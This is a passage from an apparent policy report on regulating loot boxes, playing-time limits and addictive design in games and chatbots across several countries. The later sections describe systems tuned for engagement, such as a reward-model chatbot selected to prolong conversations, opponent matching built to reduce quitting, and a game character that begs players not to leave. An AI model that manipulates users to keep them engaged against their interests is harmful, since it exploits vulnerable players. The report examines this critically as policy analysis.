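| Odds for every loot box they found | 2 |
| A way to get a refund from within the game | 3 |
| A notice of paid random items in Apple's App Store | 4 |
| A notice of paid random items on Google Play | 6 |

The sample of eight games is small, but the failures involved basic promises that a company could keep by adding a line of text. Most of the games also gave odds for each class of prize rather than for each item.

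The share of children who spent money on loot boxes may be well below the 45% that DCMS announced. According to Indie Tooling, the 1,127 children behind that figure had paid for loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency during the past year. Premium currency can also buy items that the player chooses, such as a costume. Of the children who had spent money, 78% said it was their own.

Sources disagree about how far the figure applies to British children in general. PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026) calls both surveys representative, but Indie Tooling reports that the school survey used a convenience sample of schools that were available and willing. Indie Tooling's description is more cautious and fits how school surveys usually work.

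Far more children said they bought such items than parents said their children did. The two surveys used separate samples, so this doesn't prove that particular parents were unaware of their own children's purchases, but about a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes or related currency. Parents were much more aware of the controls, and 84% knew of some form of adult approval. Many parents bought loot boxes or similar items for their children, but PUBLIC found that considerably fewer had agreed on a spending limit or on what the child could buy. A parent who approves a purchase of gems may not realise that the child will spend them on random draws.

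The surveys found large gaps in the protections well after the industry's deadline, but a single round can't show whether children's spending rose or fell after 2023. The evaluation is also not entirely independent of the earlier studies, because Xiao worked on it as a paid consultant.

The government responded with another voluntary programme, a four-point plan covering better age checks, awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring with regular reports. Ukie has agreed to lead it. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the industry's plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress lags. The reporting duty is the most useful addition, because in 2023 nobody had to publish figures showing whether the principles were working.

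### Age ratings in Australia and Europe

Australia has tied loot boxes to age ratings since 22 September 2024. Games that sell random items must carry at least an M rating, which recommends them for people aged 15 and over. Games with simulated gambling, such as a virtual casino, get an R18+ rating, which makes it illegal to sell them to minors. The M rating is only advice, so a 12-year-old can still buy the game and the loot boxes in it. The new minimum does not automatically apply to games that already had a rating.

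PEGI made a similar change in June 2026. Newly submitted games with paid random items, including card packs, gacha draws and paid keys that open random rewards, now get a rating of 16 or higher. *EA Sports FC*, the successor to *FIFA*, went from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16. According to Indie Tooling, the Games Rating Authority, which handles PEGI ratings in Britain, began re-rating older digital games in October.

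The same revision covers features that press players to return, which PEGI calls "play-by-appointment". A game that rewards players for returning, for instance with daily quests, gets at least PEGI 7. A game that punishes them for staying away, by removing content or progress, gets at least PEGI 12. PEGI treats even these punishments as a smaller risk than random purchases.

A game's rating reflects its loot boxes only if someone notices them. For most mobile games, the developer fills in an automated questionnaire and receives a rating at once. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) examined an earlier and simpler measure, a label stating that a game contains random purchases. It reported that 71% of popular Google Play games known to contain loot boxes did not have the label. An incorrect answer had few consequences for a developer at that time. Developers now have more to gain from one, because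 an honest answer can move a game from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16, and parents' rating filters can then block it for their children.

The new ratings are too recent for good evidence of their effect. They could change what parents allow, and they could also lead publishers to remove loot boxes from children's games to keep a low rating. The second effect would protect children whose parents never look at ratings, and researchers could measure it by counting loot boxes in games still rated PEGI 3, 7 or 12.

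### Brazil's ban for minors

Brazil's Law 15,211 of September 2025, often called the Digital ECA, bans loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to access. It has been in force since 17 March 2026. Regulators don't need to show that a loot box is gambling or that its prize is worth money, so the arguments that decided the Dutch and British cases don't apply. Spritzer and colleagues describe the ban as a public health measure. The ban is based on the view that adolescents are especially vulnerable to unpredictable rewards.

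The scope of Brazil's loot box ban depends largely on the phrase "likely to access". Under the law, the relevant conditions are whether the product appeals to minors, how easily they can get it, and whether it poses a significant risk to their privacy, safety or development. Mayer Brown's *Enforcement of Brazil's ECA Digital introduces new obligations for companies* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether all three must hold. If they must, a publisher could argue that its game is exempt because it poses no significant risk, but if one is enough, the ban could reach almost any popular game.

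Decree 12,880, issued the day after the law took effect, lets publishers keep selling loot boxes to adults if they verify players' ages or offer minors a version of the game without loot boxes. Ticking a box or typing in a birth date does not count as verification. The law also provides for default settings against compulsive use.

The maximum fine is 10% of the company group's revenue in Brazil. Where that figure is not available, fines range from 10 to 1,000 reais per registered user, up to 50 million reais (about $9.4 million) per violation, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The authorities can also suspend or block a service. The national data protection agency, ANPD, enforces the law and was monitoring 37 companies before the law took effect. As of April, it planned to begin with app stores and operating systems, make sanctions available from November 2026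 and start formal enforcement in January 2027.

Some publishers acted before sanctions were possible. Riot Games, for example, closed *League of Legends* to players under 18 in Brazil in March 2026. This goes further than the ban requires, since teenagers lose the whole game and not just its random purchases. A large publisher may find that cheaper than building a separate version for one country, but it also gives teenagers a strong reason to borrow an adult's account.

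Spritzer and colleagues call Brazil's law a natural experiment. Its age limit could provide a good test because Brazilians just under 18 are much like those just over 18, except that only the older group can legally buy loot boxes. If the younger group spent less in total, the ban would have done more than shift their spending to other purchases. Researchers would need payment records and a way to adjust for teenagers who play on an adult's account.

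### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and they may change it substantially. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The Parliament showed some support in November 2025, when it passed a non-binding resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 92, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. Agence Europe's *Spain wants "clear safeguards" for minors in future Digital Fairness Act* reports that Spain has asked for limits on loot boxes and "pay-to-win" purchases.

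EU consumer law already applies to some sales tactics in games. *Feedback to EU Commission Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists direct appeals to children to buy, false claims of scarcity and time-limited offers among the practices that authorities have challenged. But it also describes serious difficulty in addressing the full range of harms from game design. Authorities have had to argue each case from general rules on unfair practices, which were not written for in-game purchases.

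The proposal replaces those general rules with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 countries, as European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, and adds specific duties. Its term for loot boxes, "paid-for variable reward systems", also covers prize wheels and card packs. Because the term describes how a purchase works, a publisher can't escape the rule by calling its loot boxes something else. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, sets out the main rules for games:

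| Purchase | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Paid random rewards | Allowed if the game shows what can drop and the odds, and lets players switch the system off | Banned |
| Items priced in paid virtual currency | Allowed if the game shows the price in real money | Currency off until a parent approves it |
| Pay-to-win and paid progress | Allowed | Banned |

The proposed price rule for virtual currency also covers bulk discounts. For example, a player might pay €10 for 1,000 coins and get 250 more as a bonus. Counting the bonus, a 500-coin item would cost €4, but the game would have to ignore the bonus and show €5. The player would then see the cost of each draw without having to calculate it.

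The act would also let players turn off features that encourage compulsive use. The consumer group BEUC had asked for stronger measures in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which called for an end to paid loot boxes and premium currencies, including for adults.

Enforcement would change as much as the rules. Any breach of the new duties would automatically count as unfair, so an authority would not have to prove that a design had distorted players' decisions. In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could investigate directly and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In coordinated cases, the maximum national fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. For a publisher with worldwide sales of €5 billion, a 6% fine would be €300 million,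 compared with Belgium's maximum of €800,000.

The biggest dispute is about which games count as directed at minors. The stricter rules apply to those games, and to any player the company knows "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Under a leaked draft described in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU's draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), a rating suitable for under-18s could count as evidence that a game is aimed at them, and minors would be a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it.

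Two industry groups, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, argue that in practice this would treat every game rated below PEGI 18 as a children's game. Since June 2026, games with loot boxes have been rated PEGI 16 because of them, and Petrov notes that this rating would then help to place them among the games that may not sell loot boxes. On this reading, a football game would need a PEGI 18 rating to sell card packs, even to adults.

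The industry interprets the proposal in the strictest possible way. Petrov describes ratings as one kind of evidence alongside account data and marketing, so a publisher could use the other two to show that its players are mostly adults. But a publisher planning a game two years ahead wants a clear threshold, and the proposal doesn't set one. The German trade association also objects that the same bans apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

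A gap that has attracted less attention is that companies would not have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A publisher that sells a game rated PEGI 18 and never checks ages may therefore have little certain knowledge of its teenage players. The proposal leaves age checks largely to a separate bill, the EU KIDS Act, so the ban's reach will also depend on what happens to that bill.

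It is also unclear whether switching off a child's virtual currency would only stop new purchases or also freeze coins the child already has. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence. Supercell's chief executive, Ilkka Paananen, warned in 2025 that tighter rules on game currencies would "cripple the industry" without protecting players.

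### Consumer protection and gambling claims in the United States

No US statute expressly classifies loot boxes as gambling. *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (Hoppe, 2026) explains why regulators have turned to consumer protection law instead. Gambling laws usually require the prize to be a "thing of value", and a virtual sword that nobody can sell may not qualify. Under consumer protection law, the regulator has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, regardless of what the prize is worth.

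*Genshin Impact* is a role-playing game that sells random draws for characters. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, accused its publisher of misleading players about the odds and cost of the best prizes, and of collecting children's personal data without parental consent. It said players had to convert money through several virtual currencies before making a draw, which hid what they were spending.

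In January 2025 the publisher agreed to pay $20 million and change how it sells loot boxes in the United States. It may not sell them to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. It must publish the odds and the exchange rates between its in-game currencies, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. These terms resemble parts of the European proposal, but they bind only this company. Other publishers can treat the terms as a warning about what the agency considers deceptive, or wait to see whether it brings another case.

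In February 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued Valve under gambling law over loot boxes in *Counter-Strike 2*, *Dota 2* and *Team Fortress 2*. Valve runs a marketplace where players can sell their prizes for credit to spend in its store, and some outside sites pay cash for them. These sales make it much easier to argue that the prizes have value. If the state wins on that ground, the ruling would threaten games with resale markets but would do little about games such as *Genshin Impact*, whose players can't sell the characters they win to one another.

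## Limits on playing time and on design that prolongs use

Loot box rules don't apply to a game that sells no random items. Players may still play longer than they intended when a company charges a flat monthly fee, as Google does for Genie 4. Governments have responded to such overuse by limiting children's playing time or by restricting features that prolong play for people of any age.

### Playing-time limits in China and South Korea

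China's first system, from 2007, required online games to halve the points a minor earned after three hours of play in a day and to award none after five. In November 2019 the government replaced it with a hard limit. Companies had to stop under-18s from playing for more than 1.5 hours a day, or three hours on public holidays, and lock them out between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

Since September 2021, minors in China have been allowed to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut their allowance for an ordinary week from 10.5 hours to three. Players must register under their real names, and Tencent, the country's largest games company, has used face scans to catch children using adults' accounts.

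From November 2011, South Korea required online games to block under-16s from midnight to 6 a.m., a rule often called the Cinderella law. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 2014, but parliament repealed it in 2021.

The government explained the repeal by pointing out that the law covered PC games but not most mobile games, while children by then mostly played on phones. Officials also wanted to leave the decision to families and respect young people's rights. Pressure for repeal grew in 2021, when *Minecraft* in effect became an adults-only game in South Korea. Its owner, Microsoft, was moving players to Xbox accounts, which it offered only to adults there because it had not built a separate night-time lock for children. Under a voluntary system that remains in place, parents or players under 18 can ask a company to block play during certain hours.

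### What the Chinese telemetry showed

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of a playing-time limit. An earlier study of South Korea's law found no fall in playing time, but it relied on self-reports. Zendle's team used telemetry from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and record play. The data covered about 7 billion hours of play in China during the 11 weeks before the 2019 rules and the 11 weeks after, ending just before the Covid-19 pandemic.

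The researchers defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of player profiles met this definition before the rules and 0.88% afterwards, so the odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14. Before seeing the data, the researchers had decided that only a factor of 2 would matter in practice, so they treated the result as no meaningful change. Average playing time also rose, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.

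Several checks gave the same picture:

- Heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks, although none of them had introduced such a rule.
- The team followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks. Their odds of heavy play were 1.25 times as high under the rules, after allowing for the way people gradually lose interest in a game. This group could include players who used software to appear to be abroad.
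- Weekly installs fell from about 127 million to 119 million, so there was no sign of children creating new accounts in large numbers.
- After the stricter 2021 limit, the share of heavy players rose from 0.44% to 0.59%.

The main weakness is that Unity's data did not include players' ages. The rules applied only to minors, who accounted for 6.4% of playing time on Tencent's games in September 2020, according to the company. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rules had stopped every one of them, the overall rate would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Tencent's figure dates from after the 2019 rules, so the share may have been higher before them, but even if it was 20%, the rate would have fallen only to 0.62%.

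Even if the rules had worked completely, the result could therefore have counted as a failure by the researchers' own threshold. Ordinary fluctuations could also have hidden the effect, since comparisons between single weeks before and after the rules gave factors from 0.61 to 1.68. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate children from adults, but they still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. A rule for minors could hardly have caused a large fall in heavy play overall, and their data are better evidence against such a fall than against a fall among children.

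The choice of games also matters, because Zendle's team thinks the Unity data come mainly from small developers, which are less able than Tencent to check ages. Children may have played big publishers' games less and small developers' games more, or borrowed a parent's account. In November 2022 a Chinese industry body announced that more than 75% of young players now played for less than three hours a week. The body had an incentive to report good news, and its figure can't show how much young people played on accounts registered to adults.

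Regulators could apply a limit on hours to a generated game as easily as to any other online game, because they don't need to know which feature keeps people playing. But the limit restricts a child who plays happily for two hours as much as one who can't stop, and it doesn't protect adults.

### The European case against TikTok

The European Commission has targeted design rather than hours of use. On 6 February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that the short-video app TikTok breaks the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The press release, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), lists four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system, which chooses the next video for each user.

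The Commission's reasoning resembles the theory of reward schedules. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) summarises the Commission's view that TikTok "rewards" users with new content, which increases the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behaviour and weaker self-control. The Commission also warned of an "autopilot mode", which is similar to the absorbed state that slot machine players describe.

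According to PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission criticized TikTok for giving too little weight to signs of compulsive use when it assessed the risks of its design. These signs included how much minors use TikTok at night and how often users reopen the app. Both are easy to extract from telemetry. Night-time use is more informative than total hours because it probably reduces children's sleep, but neither night-time use nor the frequency of reopening shows whether someone has tried to stop.

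*EU charges TikTok over addictive design under Digital Services Act* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the Commission judged TikTok's existing screen-time tools and parental controls insufficient. Users can easily dismiss the time reminders, and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. The Commission suggested that TikTok may have to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks, especially at night, and altering the recommender system.

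TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings*). The company has a right to reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The case is interesting for games because the Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok made any particular person ill, only that the company failed to assess and reduce a serious risk. However, the duty to assess and reduce such risks applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law defines a platform as a service that makes its users' content available to the public, so a game that generates scenes privately for one player isn't one, whatever its size. A public gallery where players share their worlds might be, but Genie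 4 has far too few subscribers to reach the threshold.

### Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law, has no such threshold. In the leaked draft quoted by Mobilegamer.biz, Article 17 covers features that "encourage compulsive or excessive use". *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) confirms that the published proposal keeps the article and gives the main examples: autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Companies would have to let users switch such features off.

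According to European Commission plans reported on the day of publication, the duty would cover features designed to encourage compulsive use and features that the company could reasonably foresee would do so. A developer whose system had learned by trial and error that cliffhangers keep people playing could not avoid responsibility simply by saying that nobody had planned it.

EU consumer law mainly protects people's decisions about buying things, so it is an awkward fit for a product that takes users' time rather than their money. The proposal therefore treats the choice to continue using a service as a "transactional decision", which Sibony and colleagues welcome as a clarification of existing law. They also note that the Commission could update Article 17 without passing a new act, and that a separate article bans designs that undermine compliance. A company that placed the off switch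 six menus deep would risk breaking that ban.

With the EU KIDS Act, the term "addictive design" appears for the first time in the binding provisions of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The Commission had considered going further in early 2025, when its options included switching addictive design features off by default and banning the most harmful ones aimed at children, according to a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

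The Commission rejected the default for all users partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies test and profit from. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with so many confusing choices that users blame the law. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be off until a user turned them on. The respondents were not a random sample, so this figure is a weak guide to what most users want.

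Tools that rely on users' own effort to limit their use may have little effect. Internal documents disclosed in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024 described TikTok's test of a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use. Average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or by 1.4%. A switch that removes infinite scroll may do more than a prompt for those who use it. But few Australians used the voluntary limits on gambling machines, and people may be just as unlikely to use a switch in a settings menu.

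The case for leaving the choice to users depends on the difference between heavy and compulsive use. Most people who keep up a streak in a game come to no harm, and some enjoy it. A ban would take the feature from all of them, while an off switch would let them keep it. Turning streaks off by default is a compromise, since keen players could still turn them on. But it would probably reduce use much more than an off switch does, which helps explain why companies dislike it. European games trade bodies already call the proposal's limits on features that keep players coming back "unworkable", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026).

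The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the whole act could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that this includes the value of lost time. The figure also covers areas such as subscriptions and hidden fees, so it isn't an estimate for Article 17 alone.

Article 17 looks likely to apply to a generated game with talking characters. Its examples include streaks, and a character who begs the player not to leave could fall under "certain AI interactions". It is less clear what a company would have to switch off if it had trained the whole model to lengthen play. Autoplay has its own code, but a tendency to end every scene with a question might be spread through the model's weights. The company might have to offer a second model without that training.

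### Juries and state laws in the United States

In the United States, much of the pressure to curb addictive design has come from private lawsuits. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury returned the first verdict in these cases against social media companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as K.G.M., said she had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine, and that their design had worsened her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial.

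The jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube had been negligent in designing or operating their services and had failed to warn of the dangers, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm to the plaintiff. It awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%. Jurors then added $3 million in punitive damages, which brought Meta's share to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

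The money is trivial for the companies, but the trial was a test case for well over a thousand similar claims. The jury considered only one person's history, so its verdict doesn't settle the scientific question. "A substantial factor" need not be the main cause, and Meta argued that K.G.M.'s difficulties came from her family life. Researchers have the same dispute over gaming disorder.

K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. A company that sells a generated game would have a weaker claim to this protection, since its own model produces the scenes and dialogue. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability case proceed against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. She had sued after her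 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case.

State legislatures have tried to restrict design directly, and the industry group NetChoice has challenged many of their laws on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. A 2024 California law bars companies from giving minors an "addictive feed", one that selects posts using information about the user, unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law, but it blocked a rule that would have hidden the number of likes by default. The court found that NetChoice had not shown enough to defeat the law as a whole. It did not rule that all such feeds lack constitutional protection, and individual companies could still bring their own cases.

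Virginia set a milder time limit than China's. By default, under-16s could use each social media app for one hour a day, and parents could change the limit. A federal judge blocked enforcement in early 2026 while the case continued. The two outcomes suggest that an American state has a better chance of defending a rule about how software selects content than a cap on how long people may see it, but two early rulings are weak evidence of a general pattern.

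Neither approach would transfer easily to generated games. California's definition of an addictive feed, like the one in a similar New York law, covers media that users have made or shared. It would not cover a scene that the company's model generates for one player, so the laws might apply to a feed of shared worlds but not to play inside one. Games also have strong constitutional protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and held that games count as speech, like books and films. A state would have to argue that it was regulating how a system exploits telemetry and not the story it generates, and the two may be hard to separate when the system writes the story.

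### Break reminders and other rules for companion chatbots

The closest precedents for regulating generated games with talking characters are laws on companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 and finalised them in 2026. The table gives the draft Chinese provisions.

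| Place | Duty during long use | Would it reach a character in a game? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Every three hours, remind users known to be minors to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Not if the character can discuss only the game |
| New York | At the start and every three hours, tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human | Only if the character remembers the player, asks unprompted about feelings and keeps up personal conversation |
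| China | After two hours of continuous use, remind users of any age to pause | Probably, if the character simulates a person and engages the player emotionally |

New York's notice addresses the risk that people forget they are talking to software. Though often described as a break reminder, it doesn't tell anyone to take a break. People can know they are talking to software and still be unable to stop, just as slot machine players can be unable to stop even though they know they are facing a machine.

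California's three-hour interval between reminders is also long enough that a teenager who talks to a character for two and a half hours every night might never see one after the conversation starts. The reminders are on by default, though, which avoids the main objection to Article 17.

California's exemption for games is narrow. A character qualifies only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on other subjects unrelated to the game. A shopkeeper who can talk only about swords and potions is exempt, but one played by a language model that can also discuss the player's parents' divorce is not. The law applies to a character without the exemption only if it also meets the definition of a companion, which includes being able to meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Developers can therefore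 stay outside the law by keeping characters on topic or giving them no memory, but players may find such characters dull.

An early version of the Californian bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. This is close to a textbook definition of variable reward schedules. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed. It would have been hard to apply, because almost any good conversation is rewarding at unpredictable moments.

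China's draft went furthest on dependence. It prohibited companies from designing services to make users addicted or to replace their social contacts, and required them to step in when a user showed signs of extreme emotion or dependence. It also required an easy way to leave and barred services from trying to keep users who ask to stop. Britain's gambling rules contain a similar ban, and a regulator could test compliance with both by telling the software a hundred times that the player wants to leave and reading its replies. Detecting dependence is much harder, because a company would have to analyse intimate conversations closely. The same analysis could help it identify the users who are easiest to keep.

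A generated game in China could fall under both these rules and the playing-time limits. A 15-year-old would then lose access after an hour, before the two-hour reminder appeared, so the reminder would matter mainly for adults.

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the chatbot rules in any of the three places. Starting in July 2027, companies covered by California's rules must report annually to the state on how they respond to users with suicidal thoughts, including how often they refer people to crisis services. These reports won't show whether users took breaks when reminded.

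## How games and chatbots are tuned to the individual user

Software that adapts to each player is harder to regulate than visible features such as autoplay or infinite scroll, because two people with the same game may get different levels, opponents or dialogue. Companies have tested this kind of adaptation on hundreds of thousands of people, mainly to see whether it keeps them playing and spending money.

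### The adaptation loop

An adaptive game logs what a player does, predicts whether the player will quit or pay, chooses a change, observes the result and updates its predictions. Then it starts again. When it chooses a change, it picks the action *a* that maximizes

E[*Y* | *x*, *a*]

Here *x* is the player's record and *Y* is the engagement objective, such as minutes played tomorrow. The expression is the predicted average of *Y* if the system takes action *a* with a player whose record is *x*.

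Suppose a puzzle game has a normal and an easy setting, and a player has just failed the same level five times. From the records of similar players, the system makes these predictions:

| Setting | Chance that the player returns tomorrow | Minutes played by those who return | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| Easy | 75% | 28 | 21 |

The system chooses the easy setting. But if only 65% of the next thousand such players return, and they play for 27 minutes, the new estimate for the easy setting is 17.6 minutes and the system switches back to the normal setting. It also has to try the setting with the lower estimate occasionally, because otherwise it could not correct an estimate that was too low.

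Changing the objective can reverse the choice. If 2% of players on the normal setting buy a $4 booster, compared with 1% on the easy setting, the normal setting earns 8 cents per player and the easy one 4 cents. A system that maximizes spending would then choose the normal setting and leave the player stuck. Neither objective measures whether the player is enjoying the game or meant to stop an hour ago, so the company would have to add that to *Y*.

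A game could adapt more than its difficulty. *Living games are here* (Buser, 2025) describes games that learn how someone plays and adjust the environment, characters and storylines to suit them. Buser is Google Cloud's director for games and was promoting its tools to developers, so the article describes a company's ambition and isn't evidence of how such games affect players.

### Experiments on difficulty

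*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) points out that games are most entertaining when the challenge matches the player's skill, and that skill varies widely. This gives developers a good reason to adjust difficulty.

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes a system, developed by researchers at Electronic Arts, that adjusts difficulty to keep players in a game as long as possible. The researchers modelled a player's progress as a network of stages, with a probability for each move from one stage to another, and the system changed those probabilities by adjusting the difficulty. In the company's games, it had a neutral effect on revenue and increased engagement by up to 9%, though the typical gain may have been smaller.

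*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) reports a larger effect in a randomized experiment on about 330,000 players of a free mobile puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. The game's publisher ran the experiment from 11 June to 3 August and included only players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The publisher gave about 42% of them adaptive difficulty and left the rest on the usual setting.

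Every midnight, the system counted how many rounds of the puzzle game each player in the adaptive group had played in the past seven days. For players who had played just under 20, it made pieces of the same colour 20% more likely to appear together on the board and helpful special pieces 10% more likely to appear. For those who had played five or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. British rules forbid online gambling games from changing a player's chances in this way, but they don't cover puzzle games.

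| Outcome | Usual difficulty | Adaptive difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won on the first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Players who returned within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |

Over 30 days, people in the adaptive group played about ten more rounds than those in the other group, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as roughly a 20% increase in engagement.

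Easier boards increased total spending, although the publisher had expected them to reduce it, since players buy boosters when they are stuck. Booster use did fall on the first day, from 2.3% to 2.0% of rounds. But the game also has "gates", which block new levels for five days unless the player pays about $1 in virtual currency. Players who had progressed faster were more willing to pay at a gate, and they also played more rounds in which they could spend money.

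Ascarza and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at seven or eight cents per player over 30 days, using typical advertising prices and the average purchase. Players who had spent money before brought in more than twice as much extra revenue as the average player, and 94% of it came from purchases. A company that tunes its system to maximize spending would therefore have a reason to concentrate on people who already pay. Loot box surveys suggest that some of the heaviest spenders have gambling problems.

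The experiment tested a fixed rule that the publisher wrote by hand, so it doesn't show what a system that learns from each result could achieve. It also excluded people who were playing heavily at the time, the group most likely to use games compulsively.

The rule also can't distinguish players who are trying to quit from those who are bored, a problem the results can't reveal. Someone who used to play 100 rounds a week and is trying to quit might get down to four. The system would then make the game as easy as possible, just when the player is trying to stop. Columbia Business School, in a summary of the research, advises companies to make games easier "especially for players at risk of leaving". That is sensible for winning back bored players, but a company that follows this advice needs some way to recognize people who want to leave.

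### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

In a game between two people, the difficulty depends largely on the opponent. Most games try to match players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed matching players so that as few as possible would quit. The study used records of 36.9 million one-on-one matches between 1.68 million players of an Electronic Arts game.

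A player's recent results were a useful guide to who would quit:

| Last three results, latest last | Players who then stopped for at least a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | About 2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Anna has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. If Anna beats Ben, their risks of quitting add up to 7.6 percentage points (2.7 for Anna and 4.9 for Ben). If Ben wins, the total is 8.8 (5.1 for Anna and 3.7 for Ben). The system can therefore lower the combined risk by pairing them when Ben is the weaker player, because his probable defeat helps to keep Anna playing. A fair match would give both an equal chance of winning.

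Chen and colleagues tested their matchmaking method in a simulation, with 10,000 rounds for each of five group sizes. In groups of 200 to 500 players, the method kept an average of 0.7% more players per round than matching by skill. In groups of 100, it kept 1.2% fewer. They calculated that a 0.7% advantage would grow to 15% over 20 rounds, but this assumes that the method works equally well in every round.

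The simulation also used the same statistical model to choose the pairs and to decide who quit, so it could not have shown whether the model was wrong about real people. The paper is better evidence of what a company could try than of what would happen if it did. Chen and colleagues note that the same method could maximize playing time or spending instead.

None of these three studies measured loss of control.

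### Chatbots selected for engagement

The same loop works for conversation. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a small second model, called a reward model, trained on past conversations to predict whether a user would keep talking after a particular reply. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one this model scored highest.

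This method leaves the chatbot unchanged, so a company can add an engagement objective to a model that someone else built, as long as it can generate several responses and has enough telemetry to rank them. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

The company compared three versions of the reward model with the unaided chatbot in a 30-day live test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One version predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button for a different one. The third combined the two.

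| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30% increase would raise that share to 13%.

Irvine and colleagues found that the chatbot version that lengthened conversations the most had the lowest user retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked improved retention more, so a company that wants people to return has some commercial reason to please them instead of just prolonging conversations. However, the study did not examine whether users were better off.

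### Manipulation of a susceptible minority

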